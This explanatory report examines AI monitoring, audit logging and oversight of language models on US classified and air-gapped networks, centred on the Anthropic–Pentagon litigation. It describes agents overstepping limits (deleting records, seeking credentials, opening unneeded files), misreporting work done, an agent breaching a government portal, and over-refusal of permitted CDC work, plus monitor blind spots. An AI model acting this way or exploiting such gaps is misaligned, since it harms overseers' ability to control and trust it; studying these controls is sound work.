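# AI Monitoring and Audit Logging on Classified and Air-Gapped Government Networks

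## Classified networks, the AI models on them, and what monitoring means

Governments keep classified information on computer networks that have no direct connection to the internet. Since 2024 the United States has been putting large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, on some of these networks. Analysts and military staff use the models to search and summarise material that is not allowed to leave the network. Newer models can also act as agents, opening files and running tools without a person directing each step.

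AI monitoring means watching what a model on a classified or air-gapped network does and what people ask of it. Audit logging means keeping a protected record of who did what and when, so that someone can reconstruct events later. A developer does much of this on its own servers for its public products. On an isolated network, the developer may see nothing, so the agency or a contractor has to do the work, and in the worst case no one does. Most of the public evidence is American, and much of it exists only because one developer, Anthropic, sued the Pentagon in 2026.

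### Levels, compartments and domains

American officials classify information by the harm its disclosure could do. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, information is Confidential if disclosure could cause "damage" to national security, Secret if it could cause "serious damage" and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage". A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that a person can hold information up to one of those levels. Companies need clearances as well. Anthropic spent 18 months in vetting before a Pentagon security agency granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* that the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued in the company's suit on 27 August 2026.

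To read a classified file, a person needs both a clearance and a need-to-know, meaning that their duties require the information. The most sensitive material is held in compartments, which are subjects within a classification level that have their own access lists. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarines has no right to read a compartment on human sources. These rules also apply to people who monitor an AI model. Someone who reviews a flagged prompt sees whatever the user pasted into it, so the reviewer needs the clearance and compartment access for that material, and duties that require reading it.

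The labels are also often wrong. In October 2026 the trade outlet ExecutiveGov reported on a Pentagon memo that orders a pilot of AI tools for classifying documents. An Air Force notice from August said that hundreds of officials with original classification authority rely on outdated programs, resulting in high error rates and frequent overclassification. A log that takes its label from a document the user pasted in will copy any error in that label.

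A security domain is a network, or part of one, that operates under a single classification level and security policy. Examples include the Pentagon's SIPRNet, which carries Secret material, and JWICS, which carries Top Secret intelligence. Data passes between domains only through an approved system called a cross-domain solution, or on media that someone carries across.

The Pentagon grades cloud services by impact level, or IL. IL4 and IL5 cover unclassified information, however sensitive, and IL6 goes up to Secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Claude's authorization at IL4 and IL5 in June 2025 therefore did not cover Secret documents. The Pentagon also refers to an IL7, which its announcements do not define but which presumably covers Top Secret work. "National security system", a term used in many of the rules, is a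 separate category that US law defines largely by what the system does (intelligence work, command of forces, parts of a weapon) and less by the classification of its data.

### Who runs the hardware, and what can reach it

In government use, an "air-gapped" network is one with no direct connection to the internet or to networks of lower classification. It can still have tens of thousands of users.

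In a classified cloud region, a commercial provider such as Amazon or Microsoft runs data centres used only for classified work, with cleared staff and no link to its public cloud. Users connect over the government's classified networks. When Microsoft made GPT-4 available on such a service in 2024, one of its executives described "a special network that's only accessible by the US government", as Manson reported in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (2024). A classified cloud region is probably the easiest place to monitor a model, because requests arrive at a central service, professional operators are available, and there is capacity to run a second model that monitors the first. But the agency depends on the provider for part of the record.

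An enclave is a part of a network with its own access rules, often for one programme or agency. It can sit inside a classified cloud region or on servers the agency owns. People elsewhere on the same network cannot get in, even if they hold the same clearance. That includes the network's central security staff, unless the enclave's owner admits them.

A fully disconnected local installation, such as a rack of servers in a secure room, on a ship or at a forward base, has no standing link to any other system. The agency or its contractor runs the hardware, and new software, including the model's weights (its numerical parameters), arrives on physical media. Any logs that leave also travel on physical media, so nobody at headquarters sees a problem on the day it happens. Little public information exists about frontier models in such installations. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department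 of War* (2026) rules out field hardware, describing a cloud-only deployment with no models on "edge devices".

### The models on these networks since 2024

Microsoft's service went live in early May 2024 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. The company called it the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet. About 10,000 people could in theory access it, but the intelligence community had yet to test and accredit it for use. The executive, William Chappell, told Manson that the model was static, meaning it could read files but not learn from them. The model therefore retains neither the secrets in those files nor the questions people ask, so a record of the questions exists only if the network's operators log them.

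In November 2024 Anthropic joined with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, to offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies, according to Open's *The Claude War*. The California court took it as undisputed that those agencies have used Claude since 2024 and that the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic announced the models publicly that June in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, where it described them as already deployed "at the highest level of U.S. national security". The claim that they can run in Top Secret environments rests on one unnamed source, quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025).

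The arrangement broke down in early 2026 over two uses that Anthropic would not permit, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on them six months to phase them out. OpenAI reached an agreement for classified deployment the same day. That agreement does not cover Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA, which would need a new one.

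Google followed in April with a classified AI deal with the Pentagon. The Information reported it first, citing one person familiar with the matter, and The Star carried Reuters' account of that report as *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). By then xAI, the developer of Grok, also had a classified deal. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, later confirmed the Google agreement to CNBC, according to CDO Magazine (2026).

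In May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy AI at IL6 and IL7. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), lists all eight. Federal News Network had counted seven, without Oracle. The list includes model developers, a chipmaker and several cloud hosts. These agreements are weaker evidence of AI use on classified networks than a model already running there.

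Taking Claude off the classified systems took longer than the order allowed, and accounts of the process conflict. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other vendors. He said everything on Maven, the Palantir-run platform that organises the military's intelligence data, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). But several people told the BBC that Claude was still embedded in Maven in late September and was being used for intelligence analysis and in operations against Iran (BBC report, republished in MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

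Michael spoke on the record but had an interest in a smooth transition. The BBC had several sources, most of them anonymous. A log of which model answered each request on Maven would quickly settle the question, but nobody outside the government and its contractors can consult one.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, but the August ruling from California against the broader federal restrictions remains in place, as MeriTalk reported in *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Anthropic can still appeal.

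GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's best-known AI service, is not on this list because it is unclassified. Google's Gemini was the first model to go live there, after the launch in December 2025, and ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026, all at IL5 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). GenAI.mil is easy to mistake for a classified service because the Pentagon's May announcement about classified networks also cited its 1.3 million users. That figure does not show how many people use a model on a Secret or Top Secret network, and no official count of those users appears to be public.

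Other governments have disclosed far less, and mostly about hosting. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had arranged for Amazon to host top-secret material for it and its sister agencies, and in September 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a £400 million cloud contract with Google. Australia announced in July 2024 that Amazon would build a Top Secret cloud for its defence and intelligence agencies for at least A$2 billion over a decade. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025 and later that year contracted with Google for an air-gapped cloud at its joint analysis and training centre in Poland. An outsider can learn from these announcements where a model might run, but not how it would be monitored. There is no public counterpart to the American court record on that subject.

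### Logging, monitoring and auditing

People use the terms "logging", "monitoring" and "auditing" loosely, but they are different activities, and an agency can have one without the others. Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise everything on file about a named person. In logging, the system records the user, the request, the time and the response. In monitoring, a person or a piece of software reads the request, then or soon afterwards, and judges whether something looks wrong. In auditing, someone, ideally outside the team that runs the system, later reviews the records to establish what happened and whether it broke a rule.

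An agency that logs everything but monitors nothing will learn of a problem only when somebody thinks to look. If it monitors without keeping a proper log, it may get an alert but be unable to show an investigator months later what triggered it. Some monitors can also block requests. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov has a limited safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot affect the model's behaviour. This is a minimal form of monitoring, and whether it protects anyone depends on who reads the scores.

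One purpose of monitoring is to detect security breaches. Staff and software on classified networks have long looked for stolen accounts, employees reading files outside their need-to-know, and tampering with the system itself. An AI model increases the risk of a breach because a single question to it can draw on thousands of documents.

Misuse is harder to spot because the user is who they claim to be and is authorized to log in, but is using the system for an improper purpose. For example, OpenAI's agreement forbids intentional use of its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. A request that breaks this rule may look much like lawful intelligence work unless the monitor has information about who the target is and what authority the analyst is acting under.

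The model itself can also be a source of risk. The California court accepted as undisputed that language models can produce responses that diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when a model acts as an agent with little supervision. Even when the user's request is proper, such as tidying a folder, an agent might delete records or look for credentials that would let it finish faster, and the user might never notice. Traditional network security tools were built to detect suspicious behavior by people, and the activity of an agent working under a valid user's account can resemble that of an unusually busy employee.

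If the log shows an account opening forty files outside the user's assignment, the cause could be an intruder, a curious analyst or an AI agent that interpreted its instructions too broadly. An investigator can tell which only if the log records the user's requests separately from the agent's actions.

### A hypothetical enclave

Whether any of this is practical depends on the volume of requests. No agency publishes its classified usage, so all the arithmetic that follows uses a hypothetical enclave with 20,000 users who each send the model 10 requests per working day. That makes 200,000 requests a day and, over 250 working days, 50 million a year.

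The number of users is plausible, at twice the 10,000 whom Microsoft's service could in theory reach in 2024. Ten requests a day is on the high side for people typing questions. GenAI.mil's 1.3 million users generated "tens of millions" of prompts in five months, and even 90 million would come to about 70 each, less than one per working day. But many of those people will have tried the service once or twice and left, which lowers the average. Agents also raise the number of requests, since a single instruction can set off dozens of calls to the model.

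At 200,000 requests a day, spending one minute on each would take more than 400 full-time reviewers, all with the right clearances. Software therefore has to screen the requests first, and people see only the small share it flags.

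## Establishing what the developer can see

Requests to a commercial chatbot go to servers that the developer controls, where the developer's software can inspect them before and after the model answers. The developer uses this access to look for misuse, such as a user who asks for pieces of a computer virus over several sessions, and to warn or ban the accounts responsible. It can also find faults, such as a jump in refusals after an update, which probably means the new version is misreading harmless requests. Once staff have separated real problems from false alarms, they can use those examples to retrain the classifiers, small models that sort requests into acceptable and suspicious.

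The US District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection on commercial Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that look for harmful activity, and binds users to a usage policy. The layers support each other, since a policy is much easier to enforce when the safeguards show who is breaking it.

### What fails when telemetry stops

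Telemetry is the usage data that a deployed system sends back to its developer. If no telemetry leaves an isolated network, the model still works and its training still shapes its answers, but the developer can't take most of the follow-up steps it would normally base on that data.

The developer can't ban accounts on a classified network, because people log in with government credentials to a platform that the agency or a contractor runs. Detection can continue if a monitor runs inside the network, but the developer sees the results only if someone passes them on.

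Classifiers get worse more slowly. A question about disabling an air-defence radar is rare and worrying on a public service but may be part of a user's job on a Secret network. By January 2026, the usage policy that Anthropic applied to Pentagon work permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. A classifier built for the public would flag much of this work. If the developer never sees those false alarms, it can't train the classifier to avoid them, and it also won't find out about the harmful requests the classifier missed.

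Limited visibility affects fault-finding least, because users complain when a tool doesn't work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with its partners and the government to fix it. Complaints from a classified network can also reach the developer, provided someone can describe the fault without disclosing secrets.

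The Pentagon's contracts also provide a partial substitute for telemetry. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* drew on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The documents cover the prototype agreements, worth up to $200 million each, that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025. All four agreements allow the Pentagon to give the companies briefings on operational missions and benchmark datasets for military uses. A developer can use these to test its model on something like the real work. It would still not learn about misuse, because agencies won't build benchmarks from their own violations.

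### The California findings on Claude Gov

The August 2026 order contains the most detailed public account of what a developer can see on a classified network. Anthropic's role in deploying Claude Gov is limited to delivering the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. The court found that after delivery, Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts or access, alter or shut down the model. Anthropic also cannot read the risk scores that Claude Gov's safeguard records.

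The remaining safeguard is the usage policy, which the court called "a purely contractual limit" and which Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. The Pentagon's platform partners are the ones who agreed to it, so in those deployments Anthropic would probably have to go through a contractor even to complain about a breach.

The court did not say in its order who can read the risk scores, or whether anyone does. Cleared staff at the agency or the contractor may review them every morning, or the scores may be stored on a disk and never read.

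These findings rest on declarations from two Anthropic executives, its chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. The company had a reason to describe itself as powerless, because the government claimed it could sabotage military systems. But the Pentagon and its contractors, who run those systems and were well placed to prove the executives wrong, offered no evidence to contradict them.

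The government's position also changed. On 17 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. In a later filing the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". The findings are therefore strong evidence about Claude Gov but not about any other company's deployment, and nothing in the order suggests that an independent engineer inspected Claude Gov.

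Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used his company's tools in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. He said he did not know, The Intercept reported. That answer could be convenient, but it is also what one would expect given the court's findings.

In the other episode, an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation. A developer without telemetry can find out how its model is being used only by asking people. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the legality of the operation or something else. Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection, but Michael still cited the questioning in the memo that justified excluding Anthropic.

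### Control through training

Anthropic had to bring two cases because the Pentagon invoked two different supply-chain statutes, as Lawfare explained in its diary of the California hearing. The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, which sided with the Pentagon in September. The court's reasoning bears on what it means for a developer to control a deployed model.

The majority pointed to restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude, which had stopped it from doing things government users asked for. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The department could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude would fail when needed.

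This can mostly be reconciled with the California finding that Anthropic cannot enforce its policy technologically, because the two concern control at different times. Before delivery, Anthropic can make a model reluctant to do certain things. Once the model is on the network, the company cannot see whether that reluctance has any effect, adjust it, or apply the policy to a particular request. According to published accounts of the ruling, the majority relied on training and did not claim that Anthropic could access a running model. Some tension over the facts remains, because the refusals discussed in the California order happened at the CDC, on the commercial version, and the California court treated them as a problem that Anthropic had resolved.

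The statutes also differ: the one at issue in California covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the one before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The D.C. Circuit majority held that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulation whatever the motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On that reading, the statute would seem to cover a vendor-controlled monitor that can block requests. The Pentagon presumably wouldn't object to a monitor it had agreed to, but the developer would depend on its continued consent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, argued that Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product.

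In April the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In California, the government appealed the March preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

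### "Any lawful use"

The contract dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told the company to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum ordering that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. He explained the reasoning to Anthropic at a meeting on 24 February, saying that the department's other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over it.

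The policy doesn't forbid monitoring, but it changes what a monitor would have to detect. Suppose an analyst asks a model to combine location records for 5,000 people in Ohio. Under a flat ban on mass surveillance of Americans, a classifier can look for such requests, and a reviewer could recognise the violation from the request itself. Under a lawful-use clause, the same request is acceptable if the analyst has valid legal authority, which the prompt usually doesn't include. A developer's monitor can flag the request, but someone with access to the legal file, nearly always a government employee, must determine whether it broke the contract.

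### OpenAI's claim to verify its red lines

OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" in its agreement of 27 February but says it kept control over the technical safeguards. Its three red lines rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. In its public account, OpenAI says it runs the safety stack (the classifiers and filters around the model) and has "full discretion" over it. It also says that deploying only in the cloud will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, "including running and updating classifiers".

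If this is accurate, OpenAI has considerably more access than Anthropic had. But verification works only if a classifier runs inside the classified cloud where the requests are, someone answerable to OpenAI sees the results, and that person can get a violation stopped. OpenAI explicitly claims the first. On the second, it promises that cleared staff will be "in the loop" but does not say whether they can read prompts or scores. The only remedy it names for a violation is terminating the contract. It does not say whether a classifier can block a live request, or whether the department can overrule the classifier.

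The contract wording OpenAI published limits how the system can be used and refers to "well-established safety and oversight protocols", but doesn't mention classifiers, the safety stack or the company's access to data. The version The Intercept obtained has a section titled "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. That section might give OpenAI the rights the company describes, or it might equally cover how the government supervises the system. Secrecy is common in defence contracts, so the redaction doesn't suggest that the rights are missing, but it leaves outsiders with only OpenAI's word that they exist.

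Classifiers may also be unable to verify compliance with some of the contract's limits. The contract bars "intentional" domestic surveillance and "deliberate" tracking of Americans. A prompt may show that an analyst asked about a person, but often not whether that person is American or what the analyst intended. Similarly, a classifier can detect a request to rank targets, but not whether an officer reviewed the ranking before anyone fired. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself, which the agreement rules out. That is reasonable for a drone that has to work without a connection, but less convincing for a targeting system at a headquarters that is on the network all day. Classifiers could give OpenAI grounds for suspicion in many cases, which is useful but falls short of being able to "independently verify" compliance.

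Amodei was much harsher in an internal memo of 27 February, which The Information published. He called the reported "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and said that many of the public statements about it were lies. He wrote this within hours of losing the Pentagon's business to OpenAI. The California court quoted the memo because the government had relied on it, but did not decide whether he was right. His charge fits the gaps in OpenAI's account, but nobody outside the deal has the evidence to prove it.

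OpenAI said that other laboratories had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. The court's findings largely support this criticism in the case of Claude Gov. Apart from the model's training, Anthropic had only a contract, with no way to check compliance, and a set of scores that it could not read.

### The "minimal refusal rates" draft

One of the released documents, a contract update numbered P00003, suggests that the Pentagon wanted a model that would rarely refuse requests. It defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models built for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an update with that number.

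OpenAI says that the document is an early Pentagon draft, that the company rejected the phrase, and that the final contract omits it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Within days, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow. A Pentagon spokesman then said that the phrase is not in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

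The Intercept had asked only for executed contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. But agencies do sometimes release the wrong file, and OpenAI's denial is so categorical that the signed text would embarrass the company if the denial were false. (The Intercept discloses that it is also suing OpenAI over copyright.) The documents seem to establish that the Pentagon asked for low refusal rates, but not that it got them. The executed P00003 would resolve the matter. The section with the same heading in the classified agreement of 27 February is blacked out.

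Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means little or no safeguards on the model. That may overstate it, because separate software can still score or block requests to a model that refuses very little, and OpenAI says it is not supplying the Pentagon with models that lack safety training. But if the model rarely refuses, external monitoring has to catch nearly all misuse.

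### Google, xAI and the companies that host the models

Google's reported terms give the customer more control. The Information reported in April that Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, and has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. No official text is public, so the only source for these terms is the one unnamed source in that report.

A duty to adjust filters could be harmless, since a filter tuned for the public will obstruct legitimate military work. It could also let the customer switch off a check it finds inconvenient. Google could later show which had happened only if someone had recorded each change and the reason for it. If Google's terms are as reported and OpenAI's are as OpenAI describes them, the Pentagon accepted nearly opposite arrangements for the safety stack within about two months.

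There is almost no information about xAI. The Intercept found no oversight section in any of the released papers on xAI or Google. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the government has not yet produced those companies' agreements for classified networks, where an oversight section would most likely appear.

No monitoring terms appear to be public for Microsoft, Amazon Web Services or the other companies in the Pentagon's May announcement. The missing terms matter most for the companies that host models, because a host runs the servers that prompts pass through and may be able to keep records that the developer never sees.

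| Arrangement | Developer sees prompts | Developer sees risk scores | Can intervene in live use | Who controls the safety stack | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial Claude | Its software does | Not stated | In some instances | Anthropic | Findings of the US District Court for the Northern District of California |
| Claude Gov | No | No | No | Anthropic trains the model before delivery and controls nothing afterwards | Same court's findings, from company declarations that the government did not rebut |
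| OpenAI, classified cloud | Not stated | Implied by the claim to "verify" | Not stated; can terminate the contract | OpenAI | Claims by OpenAI; oversight section redacted |
| Google, classified | Unknown | Unknown | No veto over lawful operations | Google, but it must adjust filters on request | Press report with one unnamed source |
| xAI, classified | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Classified terms not released |
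| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No terms public |

### Whether the developer should be able to see

The Pentagon argues that if a military system depends on a model, a company that can access the model can fail the military at the worst moment, whether from malice, principle or a bad update. Michael's memo warned of a "black box controlled by a hostile party" and of a supplier that might disable its technology during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made a version of the argument that doesn't assume sabotage, objecting to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, and filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

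This is a good argument against letting a vendor change or stop a model in use, but it applies much less to letting a vendor see monitoring results. A developer that received a weekly table of risk scores, with no connection back into the network, could not shut anything down. The safeguard on Claude Gov only kept a record, so it posed no danger to an operation, but Anthropic still couldn't read that record.

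Letting the developer see how its model is used carries risks. Prompts on a classified network reveal what analysts are looking for, and every copy held by a contractor is another target for foreign spies. Even request counts could reveal something, for example if requests about one country tripled in a week. A developer that knows how the military uses its model can also object in public or threaten to leave. The department's reaction to one executive's question suggests it considers this a danger too. These are reasons to limit what leaves the network and who receives it, but it is harder to use them to justify showing nothing to any cleared person working for the developer.

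The department's own conduct also weakens its case. On the day it moved to exclude Anthropic, which had no access to its deployed models, the department signed with OpenAI, which says it runs and updates live software around its deployed models. Either OpenAI has overstated its role or vendor access was not the decisive objection. In court, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on a loss of trust in the company, which suggests that access was not decisive.

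Critics of the department argue that a limit does little if nobody outside the chain of command can tell whether it has been broken. For example, in his account of a December 2025 meeting, Michael said Anthropic's leaders were willing to grant exceptions to a red line if the department called them in real time. Anthropic could not see the prompts, so it had no way to know when the department should have called, and the arrangement would have depended entirely on officials volunteering to do so.

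Such limits probably still have some value. The Pentagon spent months trying to remove two restrictions that Anthropic couldn't police. When that failed, it gave up a supplier whose product Hegseth said had "exquisite capabilities". It would hardly have gone to this trouble if officials expected to ignore the wording. Government lawyers read contracts, and an employee who sees a clear breach can cite the terms. A contractual limit probably restrains people who intend to follow the rules. It is weaker against the few who don't, and against an AI agent that exceeds the limit without anyone intending it. It also doesn't let an honest department prove to a sceptic that it complied.

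Some critics of the Pentagon's AI contracts don't want developers in charge of checking either. Khlaaf told The Intercept that she worries about private corporations making decisions in warfare, including decisions about guardrails, that properly belong to the state. She also sees a conflict of interest in companies reporting on the risks of their own products, and would prefer independent assessment. A developer with full telemetry would know far more than Anthropic did about Claude Gov, but it would also be judging its own model and often its largest customer.

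## Deciding who runs the monitor and who may act on an alert

The candidates for running the monitor on a classified network are the developer's cleared staff, the cloud provider, the prime contractor that builds the model into a working system, the agency's security operations centre (the team that watches its networks for attacks) and a government body independent of the users. Each has drawbacks. Whoever runs the monitor needs permission to read the flagged material, enough knowledge of the model to interpret it, and either the power to stop a run or a fast way to reach someone who has that power.

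### The candidate operators

The developer's staff know the model best and may recognise a fault from a few lines of output because they saw it in testing. But they may not be allowed to see the output, because a company's facility clearance doesn't give its employees access to a particular compartment. OpenAI promises cleared safety researchers "in the loop", but the only staffing clause that has become public is about engineers who support users. According to The Intercept, the February amendment to OpenAI's contract lets the company embed these engineers with the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations, to help government employees install and use its system. An engineer sent to help a command use the system is badly placed to report that the command is misusing it.

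A cloud provider runs the servers, so it can capture requests that the application running on them fails to record. It also has some experience judging how models behave. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before operational use, giving it prompts that resemble real work and comparing its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests. But the tests happen before deployment, and the provider may have no role in monitoring the model afterwards. Providers also have a financial interest in the outcome of monitoring. They generally earn more when customers use more computing, Google hosts its own models, and Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, as Microsoft has in OpenAI.

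The prime contractor, which is Palantir on Maven, decides what instructions accompany the user's request and which tools an agent can use. If an agent opens a database, the contractor can probably tell fastest whether the design allowed it. But some alerts will point to the contractor's own mistakes, such as letting an agent delete files when it only needed to read them. A contractor that reviews alerts about its own system can fix such a mistake without reporting it.

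A security operations centre already has cleared staff who can disable accounts or disconnect machines, often at any hour, but they usually know little about language models. They also answer to the same leadership as the users, so while they would probably report an analyst who looked up a former spouse, they are less likely to challenge a surveillance programme that the agency's director ordered.

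An inspector general, the internal watchdog at most large American agencies, is better placed to challenge the director. But inspectors general can only make recommendations, not order anyone to shut down a system. Their work also takes months, so they are poorly suited to handling live alerts. At the Pentagon, the Inspector General Act lets the secretary block an audit that touches operational plans or intelligence matters if he judges this necessary for national security and Congress is informed.

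| Operator | Access to flagged material | Knowledge of the model | Main conflict of interest | Power to stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's cleared staff | Only what the agency grants | Best | Judges its own product and customer | None on Claude Gov; not stated for OpenAI |
| Cloud provider | Can capture requests; staff still need compartment access | Some, from testing | Earns from use; may own or fund the model | Technically yes, with the agency's consent |
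| Prime contractor | Wide within its own application | Good on tools and instructions | Alerts may expose its own errors | Can withdraw tools or features |
| Security operations centre | Wide, except where an enclave or compartment excludes it | Usually weak | Same leadership as the users | Can suspend accounts and disconnect machines |
| Independent government body | Legal right to records, with exceptions | Usually weak | Fewest | Recommends only |

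For the hypothetical enclave of 20,000 users, the security operations centre is probably the best choice to handle alerts day to day, because no other candidate combines access, working hours and the power to act. It would need help, though, because its staff know little about the model and it depends on the leadership.

### Why existing security teams may miss the model

Agencies with classified networks already monitor their users through insider-threat programmes, which Executive Order 13587 has required since 2011. The 2012 national policy on these programmes defines an insider as a person with authorized access to government resources. An AI model isn't a person, so an insider-threat office has no clear duty to treat it as a potential insider threat.

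Insider-threat methods don't transfer well to AI models either. Insider-threat staff combine network records with information about the employee, such as debts, foreign contacts or a disciplinary dispute, and a model has no such history. A model also works at any hour and can open hundreds of files in a minute on a legitimate task, so alarms tuned to human habits will go off constantly until someone raises the thresholds, and then they won't go off at all.

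Some misbehaviour leaves no unusual trace on the network. An agent might report that it checked 60 intelligence reports when it opened only 20. If the user was allowed to read every file it opened and no data left the system, a security tool that counts file access and data transfers would record a normal session. Only someone who compared the agent's claim with its actions would notice the problem.

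The same model also serves every user. Suppose that in 1% of requests on the hypothetical enclave, the agent opens one file it doesn't need. That is 2,000 files a day, but only one file per user every ten working days. Analysts who investigate one person at a time would never see the pattern. They would have to group events by model version and type of task, which insider-threat teams have had little reason to do. Suspending one user's account also wouldn't stop the model from opening unneeded files under the other 19,999.

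In June 2026, ordinary defences failed to detect an OpenAI agent that breached an Australian Medicare website, a government portal for health statistics. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look at why government systems had missed the breach. The case doesn't prove that agents are harder to detect than people, because a human intruder who found the same weakness in the public website might also have gone unnoticed.

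A combined team would include the security staff, a person who understands the model, an engineer who knows the application, and someone who can judge whether a task had a proper purpose and legal authority. They would work from one case file that shows the user's requests alongside the agent's actions. Most of them could be on call. Keeping one seat filled around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time people before leave and training. Filling four seats would take about 20 people with scarce clearances.

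The team would also need practice. The Intercept reported that the 2025 prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI provide for tabletop exercises, in which company engineers and policy experts work through simulated events with the Pentagon. An exercise built around a misbehaving agent would show whether anyone on the government's side knew whom to call, but nothing in the published descriptions suggests that the exercises include such a scenario.

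### Splitting the work between parties

SP 800-53, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls for federal systems, says that the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit functions. Banks separate duties in the same way when they don't let the employee who approves payments also reconcile the accounts. For an AI monitor, one party could supply the software, another could run it, and a third could read the alerts.

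Separating the supplier from the operator addresses much of the Pentagon's complaint about vendors. The developer can build a monitor that suits its model and hand it over, and then has no access to the network to change a threshold during an operation. However, the developer also doesn't see when the monitor is failing. An operator who doesn't understand the scores might set the threshold so high that almost nothing reaches a reviewer.

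An agency could also buy the monitor from a company other than the model's developer, in case the developer is reluctant to flag its own product's faults. However, the outside company will know less about how the model tends to fail, and the agency will have to vet and authorize another supplier.

Having one organisation run the monitor and another read its alerts protects against the operator suppressing them. If the prime contractor runs the monitor but the security operations centre receives every alert directly, the contractor can't decide which of its own errors the government hears about. However, this arrangement exposes sensitive prompts to more people, and a reader who needs context has to ask the contractor for it. On a small programme, perhaps 50 people in one compartment, the agency may be unable to find a reader who is both cleared for the material and independent of the work.

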